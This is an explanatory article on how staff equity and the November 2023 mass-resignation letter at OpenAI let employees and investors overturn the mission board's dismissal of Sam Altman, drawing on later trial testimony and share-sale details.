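# Employee equity and mass resignation threats as a check on AI lab boards

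## Mission boards, staff shares and the threat to quit

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence pay their staff partly in shares or share-like units and cannot quickly replace their researchers, which gives employees informal power over the companies' directors. The best-known use of that power came at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed an open letter saying they might resign unless the directors stepped down and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. Five days after his dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

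The board had the legal power to do what it did, and neither the employees nor the investors had a vote on who sat on it. Yet they could undo the decision in under a week, partly because of how OpenAI had arranged its ownership and partly because of the market for AI researchers.

### A board with no shareholders above it

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors and can vote out those who displease them. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with no shares. The economist Luigi Zingales explained in the *Capitalisn't* episode *Profit or Purpose?* that it was a Delaware non-stock corporation and so had no owners. According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), its certificate of incorporation gave the directors alone the power to elect and remove one another. The bylaws let a majority of them remove a colleague by written consent,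 without notice or a formal meeting.

A mission board has a legal duty to a stated public purpose, not to the financial return of shareholders. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter against a later plan to end the charity's control, cites a 1991 Delaware ruling that the people running a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Typically only the directors and the state attorney general, not staff, can sue to enforce that duty.

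Donations did not cover the cost of computing power and salaries, so in 2019 the charity set up a subsidiary that could take investment. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap that each negotiated in advance, and anything above it went to the charity. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. By 2023 Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of the operating company. The charity, the employees and the other investors held the remaining 51% through a holding company that the charity controlled.

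Holding a stake gave neither investors nor employees a say over the board. Investors received a notice advising them to view their stake "in the spirit of a donation". Employees signed similar terms, agreeing that OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the mission and the partners' interests might conflict. Altman described several of these safeguards to the US Senate in May 2023, six months before the board removed him, and added that the independent directors held no equity.

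The staff had already accepted in writing that the board might one day make their shares worthless, but the terms could not oblige them to keep working at the lab afterwards.

It is not entirely clear whether a mission board may give way to its staff. OpenAI later complained that the structure did not let directors "directly consider the interests" of those financing the mission. Hedley and colleagues replied that directors could already consider the interests of investors and employees where doing so served the charitable purpose, and that the law only forbade putting those interests ahead of it. On that reading, a board facing mass resignation must judge whether giving way would serve the mission. A laboratory that lost its researchers could do little for anyone, but the Charter also counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to achieve it, so the board might serve the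 mission without keeping the company alive.

### Pay in units that staff can rarely sell

Start-ups pay in equity because they are short of cash. A new employee receives a grant of shares or units that vests, or becomes the employee's own, in steps, commonly over four years. Many companies add a "cliff", which means that nothing vests in the first year and then a quarter of the grant vests at once. OpenAI dropped its cliff only in late 2025, as Walker (2025) reported in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. Employers like vesting because anyone who leaves early gives up whatever has not yet vested.

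What OpenAI granted in 2023 was not stock. It was the profit participation unit, or PPU, a capped claim on the company's future profits that carried no vote. Raines, in *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, describes the terms. Employees paid nothing for their units, which vested evenly over four years. In its job offers OpenAI put a value on them, and it took that value from the price investors had most recently paid to buy units from other employees. Raines also points out how PPUs differ from shares in a loss-making company. Uber listed on the stock market without ever having made a profit, and its shareholders could sell. A PPU in a company that never makes a profit pays nothing, and its holder comes out ahead only by finding a buyer who expects profits to arrive one day. OpenAI was then far from profitable. (Since the recapitalisation of October 2025 all holders have owned ordinary stock, though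 according to OpenAI's *Our structure* the charity still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.)

Employees find buyers mostly at tender offers, organised sales in which investors purchase shares or units from existing holders. Because a private company has no stock market listing, a tender offer is often the only way for its staff to turn years of equity pay into cash, and the company largely decides when one happens and who may take part. Such sales are slow to arrange. *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* (Victor and Woo) describes one that began in the autumn of 2022, alongside talks to raise billions of dollars from Microsoft, and took months to complete. Fortune (2024) reported that in a later sale to the Japanese group SoftBank, roughly 400 current and former employees could sell up to $1.6 billion of stock, or about $4 million each on average,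 provided they had received their units more than two years before.

Suppose an engineer joins with units that the company values at $2 million. After two years, half have vested, so the engineer owns $1 million on paper but has received no cash. If investors in the next tender offer pay three times the old price, each half is worth $3 million. The engineer can sell some of the vested half but must stay two more years to collect the unvested half. If the investors withdraw, the engineer still has the same units but no buyer and no reliable price. A leadership change that frightens investors can move an employee from the first outcome to the second in a day. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion was pending.

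*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, explains how equity also changes the risks that staff want their employer to take. People on salary alone tend to prefer a stable employer, since they risk being laid off if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds. People with large stakes share in the gain, so they lean towards the riskier, more profitable course. OpenAI's profit cap should in principle have weakened this effect, but a cap set far above the current price doesn't limit a holder's gains until returns reach it.

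Altman's plan from the start was for the technology to belong to the world through a nonprofit while the people building it got "startup-like compensation if it works", as he proposed in a May 2015 email that Hedley and colleagues reproduce.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard vocabulary for what the staff did comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When an organisation disappoints its customers, members or employees, they can leave (exit) or try to change it from inside by argument, petition, vote or complaint (voice). Exit is usually easier, since voice takes time and effort and may achieve nothing. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, keeps people from leaving at once and so gives voice a chance to work.

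Hirschman also saw that exit and voice affect each other. People who can easily leave may not bother to argue, but managers listen harder to people who could leave. An exit threat is a statement by staff that they will leave unless a decision changes. It combines voice and exit, because the employees are still arguing from inside, with departure as the penalty if the decision stands.

In most workplaces that penalty is mild, because the employer can hire someone else. At an AI company the staff are most of what the investors have paid for. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's average stock pay at $1.5 million per employee and the total at about 46% of annual revenue. Those figures date from more than two years after the removal, but the scarcity of staff behind them already existed. *Amoral Drift* calls such employees "superstakeholders" because they have a shareholder's interest in profit and, unlike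 a shareholder, can cripple the company by quitting. The risk of unemployment doesn't deter them much when rivals are hiring.

Scarcity alone would not be enough, though. A researcher who resigns alone gives up unvested units and loses the colleagues, computers and code that made the work possible, so each person has reason to wait and see whether the others leave. A rival that offers to hire everyone removes most of that difficulty. Microsoft made such an offer in November 2023, and it was an unusually good destination because it already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to the intellectual property in OpenAI's existing models. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. The board could not expect to keep OpenAI going if the staff moved to Microsoft, where they could plausibly expect to continue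 much the same research.

Vesting normally discourages employees from quitting, because they forfeit unvested equity when they leave. But this works only while the equity is worth something. If staff believe a board's decision has wrecked the value of their equity, they have less to lose by quitting. They also have a reason to threaten to quit, because the value may recover if the board reverses its decision.

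A comparison from Fried and Reiter suggests how much difference this makes. The only other company they know of with fully insulated directors like these is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. From 2000 it had a self-perpetuating independent board that could override its owner, Unilever, on questions of social mission. In July 2021 that board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Lawsuits and boycotts followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. The chair who had led the decision nevertheless kept the seat until December 2025, when a new parent company imposed term limits. The comparison is imperfect because the Ben & Jerry's directors never controlled the company's money or personnel, so they had less power to lose. Even so, it took more than four years for an owner to change an insulated board there, compared with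 five days for employees who had another job to go to.

### Two uses of the same threat

Staff can use this power against executives for the sake of the mission. Researchers who think a product is unsafe, or that a contract breaks the company's promises, can refuse to work on it and threaten to leave. Such a threat supports oversight, and it may address problems that directors who meet a few times a year never hear about. The people who make it also tend to lose money, because a delayed product or a lost contract lowers the value of their units. Often only a minority will sign, and a rival is less likely to hire a group that complains the industry is moving too fast.

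Staff can also threaten to quit in order to pressure a mission board on the executives' behalf, as OpenAI's staff did. Support is easier to gather in that case because the chief executive has daily contact with the staff and the directors do not, investors want the same result, and anyone who signs may be protecting a large sum in shares. *Amoral Drift* concludes that OpenAI protected its board from shareholders, who posed little threat, but left it exposed to employees and suppliers who were just as interested in profit. The paper concedes that its account of the crisis is partly speculation.

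A threat of this second kind may defeat oversight or correct a board's mistake, and its target alone doesn't show which. Directors who choose one another and answer to nobody can be wrong. The usual worry is that they will do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much, and that OpenAI's directors endangered the investors and set back their own mission. If that is right, the staff corrected a serious mistake, but if the directors had good grounds to distrust Altman, the staff disabled the only body able to act on those grounds.

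Four facts about each case help to settle the question. The first is what the staff wanted, particularly whether they asked for a change of policy or for a person to return or leave. The second is what they owned, including how much had vested, whether a sale was near, and whether success would raise or lower the share price. A demand that costs its signatories money is better evidence of conviction than one that makes them money. The third is where they could go, since a joint offer from a rival lets staff make a threat they couldn't make with only their savings to rely on. The fourth is what changed, including whether the staff got what they asked for and who could dismiss the chief executive afterwards.

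Even with all four, motives can still be mixed. An OpenAI researcher in November 2023 could sincerely believe Altman was the best person to carry out the mission and also hold units whose price depended on his return.

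## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman and Brockman ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, was its chief scientist. The other three worked elsewhere. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Removing the chief executive took four votes, so the three outsiders could not do it without Sutskever.

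Much of the evidence about what followed comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, also a co-founder, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded. The court unsealed depositions early in 2026, and the main figures testified that spring. In May the jury rejected the suit, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's shift toward profit, so the verdict did not settle whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman. Several witnesses also held large stakes in the company. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* put Sutskever's at about $7 billion and Brockman's at about $30 billion.

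### From the removal to Sunday night

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He spent about that long gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left during 2023, which gave him such a board. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo, built largely from screenshots that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had given him. He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to shut the discussions down. Murati had also taken her own concerns to the board in the weeks before, Isaac (2024) reported.

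On Thursday 16 November Sutskever and the three outsiders signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman by video call the next day, a few minutes before they told the public. The only reason they gave in their statement was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board. He quit within hours, and three researchers also resigned, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

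The directors knew of specific incidents that counted against Altman, but they published none of them during the five days. McCauley confirmed six in her deposition, excerpted in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). By her account, Altman had failed to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release, misrepresented which additions to the GPT-4 model had passed safety review, and falsely claimed she had said Toner should leave the board. Toner testified that no single act had decided the matter and that the problem was "a pattern of behavior" in Altman's honesty and in "his resistance of board oversight" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

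Investors, including Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital, spent Saturday pressing for Altman's return. Employees showed their support online by posting hearts and the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign and bring him back, but let the deadline for doing so pass. Sutskever testified that the directors held a call that weekend with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, the other directors were more supportive, and practical obstacles ended the talks almost at once.

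In a meeting with the board, OpenAI's executives argued that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that this was inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it could be consistent with the mission. Her answer is a defensible reading of OpenAI's Charter. Sutskever said under oath that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, although in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. But it was a disastrous thing to tell executives whose colleagues were already resigning, and within two days the staff were quoting it back at the board.

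Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as mediator. Murati used her position as interim chief executive to rehire Altman. That evening the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, after two other technology executives had reportedly turned down the job. In a new statement, the directors said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. This explained more than Friday's statement but still cited no incident that an employee could check. Dozens of staff announced their resignations when they heard of Shear's appointment. Shear promised to investigate how the removal had come about.

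### The text and the signatures

Overnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. The staff letter became public on Monday 20 November. In its last paragraph, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced, the signatories called for all the current directors to resign, and for the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstate Altman and Brockman.

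Only directors could fill the board's seats, so the staff needed the directors they considered incompetent to appoint suitable successors and then resign. This gave the directors leverage even after nearly the whole company had turned against them.

The signatories made demands only about people, and did not ask for a policy, a safety commitment or a change in the bylaws. They complained that the board had produced no evidence against Altman, but they did not make evidence a condition of staying, so the directors could not have met the terms by publishing the whole memo on Monday afternoon.

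The two suggested directors were also closer to Altman than most signatories probably knew. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, had been Altman's candidate for the board some months earlier. McCauley recalled in her deposition that when D'Angelo interviewed Taylor at that time, Taylor may have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Hurd, a former Republican congressman, had left OpenAI's board earlier in 2023. Toner testified that Altman had wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's political campaign while expecting Hurd to return as a director. She said Altman dropped the plan after she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

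The signatories objected mainly to the board's procedure. They wrote that the way it had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". They did not argue that Altman had been candid, and most of them could not have known. They also said that the directors had no evidence to show and had rejected the executives' proposal that they make way for "a qualified board". According to the letter, the directors had then replaced Murati within two days, "against the best interests of the company", and had said that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes much of this passage. The last charge was accurate. Sutskever later confirmed that Toner had made the remark and said she had put it even more directly.

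The threat was worded more loosely than press reports suggested. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join the new Microsoft group, but two sentences later they wrote that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their terms. The letter set no date, and an employee could sign, stay and cite the first statement. Signing therefore required little commitment, which helps to explain why so many people signed within a day. It also means that the number of signatures does not establish how many people would have left. Dozens of employees had already announced their resignations before Microsoft's offer to the whole staff was widely known. Their number is much smaller but more reliable.

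More than one version of the letter circulated. Fortune (2023) quoted a copy posted by the technology journalist Kara Swisher, in which the staff told the directors "you do not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". In Neowin's copy, the staff called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". The substance is much the same, since both versions include the Microsoft offer and the call for the whole board to resign. Somebody was probably still editing the letter after the first people had signed it.

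Published counts of the signatures vary because people kept signing. Fortune reported more than 500 on Monday and put the workforce at 700. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 of 770 by the end of that day, which left 23 people who had not signed. On Tuesday, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gave "at least 725" of about 770, presumably from an earlier tally. Other outlets printed 738 and 745, and Field (2026) gives more than 750. The first count is much lower than the rest because it was taken a few hours earlier. All the later figures fall between 94% and 97% of the staff.

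### Microsoft's offer

The signatories wrote that Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees", so they could threaten to move the whole staff there instead of leaving one by one.

Staff who moved would have left their OpenAI units behind. In a text exchange with Altman and Nadella, which Heath found among the unsealed exhibits, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares included. The lower figure is nearly twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed to OpenAI by then. It averages about $32 million for each of 770 employees, although some holdings were very large. The estimate is evidence that the people involved took the plan seriously. It is also a reason to doubt that Microsoft would have carried out the plan in full, since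 the estimate did not oblige Nadella to pay that much.

Journalists later reported that Microsoft had never made the staff a written offer and that few of them wanted to work there. The letter contains no salary, start date or promise about equity. Even Murati seems to have doubted that everyone would follow Altman. On Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the team, saying it was "very important" that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon". She meant Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who had founded the rival laboratory xAI that year.

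These doubts apply more to the threat to join Microsoft than to the threat to leave OpenAI. The 747 signatories might not have carried on OpenAI's work together at Microsoft. It is more plausible that a large part of the research staff would have left, because rivals were hiring and researchers who disliked Microsoft could go elsewhere. The difference mattered little to the directors, who could find out whether the staff were bluffing only by waiting, and who risked losing much of the company's staff if they guessed wrong.

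Nadella's own aims are less clear. He testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour behind the dismissal and that the directors had struck him as "amateur city". During the crisis he told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", meaning that it supplied OpenAI's computing power, sold access to its models and built products on top of them. In court he said he had been trying to calm customers who feared that everything would stop working if OpenAI disappeared (Lopatto, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, understood the remark as a claim to complete control and described it as "terrifying".

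Nadella acknowledged that he and his Microsoft colleagues had also discussed 14 possible directors for the next board and vetoed at least two, though he described their input as suggestions. None of the 14 joined the first new board, by Lopatto's account, and only one, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined later. The simplest explanation of Nadella's conduct is that he wanted Altman running OpenAI's research, preferably at OpenAI and otherwise at Microsoft. The hiring offer put pressure on the directors to give in, and it would bring the researchers to Microsoft if they refused.

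### Altman, Murati and the timing of the letter

Exhibits from the trial include 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. on Monday, Altman asked how the talks were going, and Murati answered "Directionally very bad". Altman offered to walk away if that would help. She told him the directors were convinced of their decision and had walked her through "all the reasons and the issues with you".

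Altman also asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Field reports that she replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want Altman's "hand on agi". Altman therefore knew of the letter before the board received it, and discussed when to use it with Murati, whose name would head the list of signatories. Early on Monday, Murati told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that Sutskever had signed "our petition".

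The messages show that management helped to time the letter and that Altman, who stood to gain most, was part of the conversation. The letter was therefore not purely a spontaneous staff protest. The messages do not establish who drafted it, and it would be a mistake to treat the 747 signatures as Altman's work, because staff had been resigning and posting in his support since Friday.

Murati affirmed at trial that Altman had set executives against one another and undermined her, and she stood by criticisms she had written down in 2022. Bensinger and Babu (2026) report that she nevertheless wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), which covered the same deposition as the court heard it, reports her saying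 that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She called her complaints "completely management related", and she could have wanted Altman to behave better without wanting him dismissed overnight.

Toner was less forgiving. She testified that the concerns Murati and Sutskever raised had materially advanced the board's own, and that after the removal Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her part in it. According to Toner, Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and would stay on as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner said Murati did not realise that her own support would legitimize it.

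Murati's signature came first on the letter, which blamed the directors for replacing her. But by Toner's account she had set conditions for keeping the job, and by her own account she had been working to bring Altman back. The letter also complained that the directors had no evidence, though Murati had supplied much of the evidence they had. Employees who saw her name at the top had good reason to conclude that the person best placed to judge Altman was on his side. Some of them might have hesitated if they had known about the screenshots, which the directors chose not to tell them about.

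Sutskever's signature broke the board's unity. He had defended Altman's dismissal to the staff on Friday. By Monday he had said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it and had signed a letter calling for his own resignation as a director. He testified that he changed sides because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed", and in court he called his support for Altman's return a "Hail Mary", as Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reported. According to CTech, he said he had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way", and he avoided the internet that weekend, so he did not know at first about the revolt or Microsoft's plans.

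He did not take back what he had written about Altman, and in 2026 he still held that a company cannot achieve a grand goal if its executives "don't have the correct information". His signature is therefore evidence that an insider with strong reasons to resist the threat believed it was real, but not evidence about whether the charges were true. An obvious alternative explanation is that he signed to protect his vested equity, which was worth about $4 billion at the time, though he said under oath that he had not worried about losing it.

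After Sutskever changed sides, three of the four remaining directors still supported Altman's removal. That majority could lawfully have carried on, or removed Sutskever as well. At the end of Monday, when 747 people had signed the letter, the three were still refusing to resign. Murati had been right that the letter alone would not persuade them immediately, though they held out for only about another day.

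### The settlement and the WilmerHale review

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday. The staff got most of what they had asked for.

| Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Resignation of all current directors | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board; D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor became chair; Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the other new seat |
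| Reinstatement of Altman and Brockman | Both returned to the company, but neither regained his seat on the board |

The old directors got some things that the staff had not offered. D'Angelo stayed on the board, so one person who had seen the evidence and voted for the dismissal would help choose the next directors. Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. The board also kept its legal power to dismiss a chief executive, since nobody had asked to change the bylaws.

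In his first statement as chair, Taylor (2023) promised to stabilise the company, build "a qualified and diverse board" and improve its governance. He said he intended to step away once this transitional work was done. He was still chair in May 2026, when he testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members".

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the review. OpenAI (2023) announced in December that the two had interviewed several leading law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board that month with three new directors, less than four months after his removal.

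The review's trustworthiness is disputed. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the lawyers had produced no written report, though many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed his account. Zilis testified that it troubled her "more than anything else" that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

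The staff had accused the old directors of announcing a conclusion about Altman without providing the evidence for it. The new directors later announced the opposite conclusion, also largely without providing the evidence, and no comparable letter followed.

### Correction or capture

The first argument for the staff is that the directors did little to justify their decision. They dismissed the head of a company of 770 people with one sentence of explanation, then gave no details when the interim chief executive, the largest investor and nearly every employee asked for them. None of those asking could vote the directors out. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, testified that the directors had rushed, were inexperienced in board matters and had taken "legal advice that wasn't very good".

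The directors' evidence was also weaker than the length of Sutskever's 52-page memo suggests. Sutskever admitted that much of the memo rested on what Murati had told him about other people's conversations. He had not checked with those people, and he knew of no director who had followed up his suggestions about whom to interview. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The directors also had not made sure that the successor they named would defend their decision. On this view, the staff did what shareholders would have done in an ordinary company by stopping a badly prepared board from wrecking the organisation it was supposed to look after. They also accepted a settlement that left Altman off the board and under investigation.

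The opposing case is that a mission board must be able to act against the wishes of investors and staff, which is why OpenAI gave only its directors the power to dismiss the chief executive. The directors said Altman kept them from knowing what was going on, and a board cannot supervise a company without that knowledge. They had evidence from two of his most senior colleagues, and the staff overruled them without having seen it. An executive who had supplied much of that evidence encouraged the staff, as did a business partner with billions of dollars at stake, and Altman was discussing when to deliver their letter. If the staff had won everything they asked for, nobody who had examined the evidence would have remained on the board, but one director did stay. The board kept its legal power to dismiss Altman, though any later director considering it would know that most of those who had last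 used it lost their seats.

The directors were at fault for failing to explain themselves, but that did not mean they had to go. The staff could have threatened to leave unless the board put its evidence before an independent investigator, with Altman suspended or reinstated in the meantime. This would have addressed the complaint about process while keeping the directors in place. Shear had already promised an investigation when the staff delivered their letter, but they still asked for the directors' resignations.

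## The $86 billion share sale and the reasons staff signed

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were about a month away from selling some of their units at roughly three times the previous spring's price. The money explains why most of the staff wanted him back, but it doesn't explain as well why 747 of them signed the November 2023 letter demanding his return.

### The Thrive tender offer

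The buyer was Thrive Capital, a venture firm founded by Joshua Kushner. It had put nearly $130 million into OpenAI earlier in 2023 at a valuation of $29 billion, according to Fortune (2023). In October, The Information's *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares at $80 Billion-Plus Valuation* reported that Thrive was organising a tender offer for staff units. The new valuation was at least three times the $27 billion that the article gave for a similar sale around April, and more than 60 times OpenAI's annualised revenue.

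The final figure of $86 billion was the implied value of the whole company, and the sum on offer to sellers was far smaller. The Information's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reported that Thrive's group planned to buy up to $1 billion of units, "and conceivably more". Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm, had committed about $100 million of it. The sellers could include earlier investors as well as employees, and some former employees also planned to take part. If the 770 current employees had shared the whole $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each. With other sellers taking part, the average would have been lower.

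When the board fired Altman on 17 November, the sale was in its final stages but no money had changed hands. The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* cited a person familiar with the deal who had expected it to close as soon as December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told the outlet that they now expected either no sale or a lower price. That night, as staff worked to bring Altman back, the outlet updated its story to say that the sale appeared safe. On Monday, when Altman appeared to be joining Microsoft, Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without him at OpenAI.

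The sale's prospects followed Altman's, falling, recovering and falling again within three days. These forecasts came from would-be sellers and journalists, not from Thrive, but an employee deciding on Monday whether to sign had little other information. OpenAI's executives also understood how much the investors mattered. On the Friday of the removal, Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called Kushner first.

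Altman's reinstatement revived the sale almost at once. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023) reported on 1 December that OpenAI was giving holders an extra month to decide whether to sell. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that the deal had closed by mid-February at the price agreed before the crisis, so the staff who sold lost no money from the delay. The Gulf News version of that story adds that OpenAI had by then discussed raising new money at a valuation of more than $100 billion. TipRanks, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI later extended the offer to some former employees.

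### Why the board did not wait

The directors could have let the sale close and dismissed Altman in the new year. Employees would then have had cash from the sale and faced no deadline.

On The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner said the directors were sure that Altman would do everything in his power to undermine the board as soon as he had "any inkling" of their plans, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. They needed four votes out of six and had exactly four, so a single leak or change of mind would have ended the attempt. By Toner's account, Altman was already trying to get her off the board in late October. If he had then filled her seat with an ally, only three of the six directors would have voted to dismiss him. Waiting for the sale would have meant keeping the secret for several more weeks while he kept trying to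 remove her.

Delay would also have been unfair to the buyers. Thrive and its partners would have bought shares at an $86 billion valuation while the company's directors were privately planning to dismiss the chief executive. American securities law forbids misleading buyers by withholding important facts, and OpenAI itself was running the sale. A board that had already made up its mind could not safely let the sale close and announce its decision a week later. It would have had to postpone the decision itself or warn Thrive, which would have ended the secrecy. This is a good argument against delay, though Toner did not make it on the podcast.

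A less flattering possibility is that the directors hardly considered the sale. According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, reproduced in *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, the old board "did not anticipate that its actions would destabilize the Company" and acted on a shortened timetable without warning key stakeholders. If the directors expected no upheaval, they had no reason to plan around a share sale. This is compatible with Toner's account, because they could have moved quickly to preserve secrecy and still had nothing to tell staff about their units, having failed to foresee the reaction.

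Waiting would probably have helped them less than it seems. A sale of up to $1 billion would have turned at most 4% of the employees' equity into cash, based on Lightcap's estimate that all of it was worth $25 billion. The rest would still have depended on what investors thought of the company and whoever ran it. Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reported that OpenAI much later bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion. That was about ten times the Thrive valuation, so most of what staff stood to gain in November 2023 was in units they were not about to sell.

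### What one employee stood to lose

An illustrative employee has vested units worth $4 million at the tender price. The rest of the example assumes that the sale lets her sell a quarter of her units and that, if half the staff leave, investors cancel the sale and value the company at 30% of the old price.

| Outcome | Cash from the sale | What she has besides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns | $1 million | Units worth $3 million | $4 million |
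| OpenAI survives but loses half its staff | None | Units worth $1.2 million, with no buyer | $1.2 million on paper |
| Everyone moves to Microsoft, which replaces the lost units | None | Microsoft stock worth $4 million, vesting over several years | $4 million, later |
| Everyone moves to Microsoft, which matches only future pay | None | Nothing for her old units | Nothing |

Moving to Microsoft could be her worst or second-best outcome, depending on whether an unwritten promise covers her old units. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that it will, moving is worth $1.2 million to her on average, the same as staying in the half-empty company. Above 30%, she should move. But even if she trusts the promise completely, moving would only match what she would get if Altman returned, and she would have to wait years for it. She therefore has good reason to threaten to leave for Microsoft, though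 she would prefer that Altman return.

This matches what several employees said afterwards. Business Insider interviewed current and former staff in December 2023, and *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* (Sohail) summarises the interviews. A former employee called the threat a bluff. A current employee said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, which they considered the slowest of the big technology companies. One employee thought Microsoft was unlikely to compensate people for the equity they left behind.

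Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, confirmed the job offer in a public post, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees angered by plans to hire OpenAI staff*. Withdrawing it would have been embarrassing, but the offer did not guarantee that Microsoft would replace several million dollars of units. Nadella said the OpenAI employees were being brought on board but, as The Decoder (2023) noted, did not explain what that meant. He also had to consider his own workforce. Microsoft had laid off more than 10,000 people that year, and many who remained were furious at the idea of matching OpenAI's salaries.

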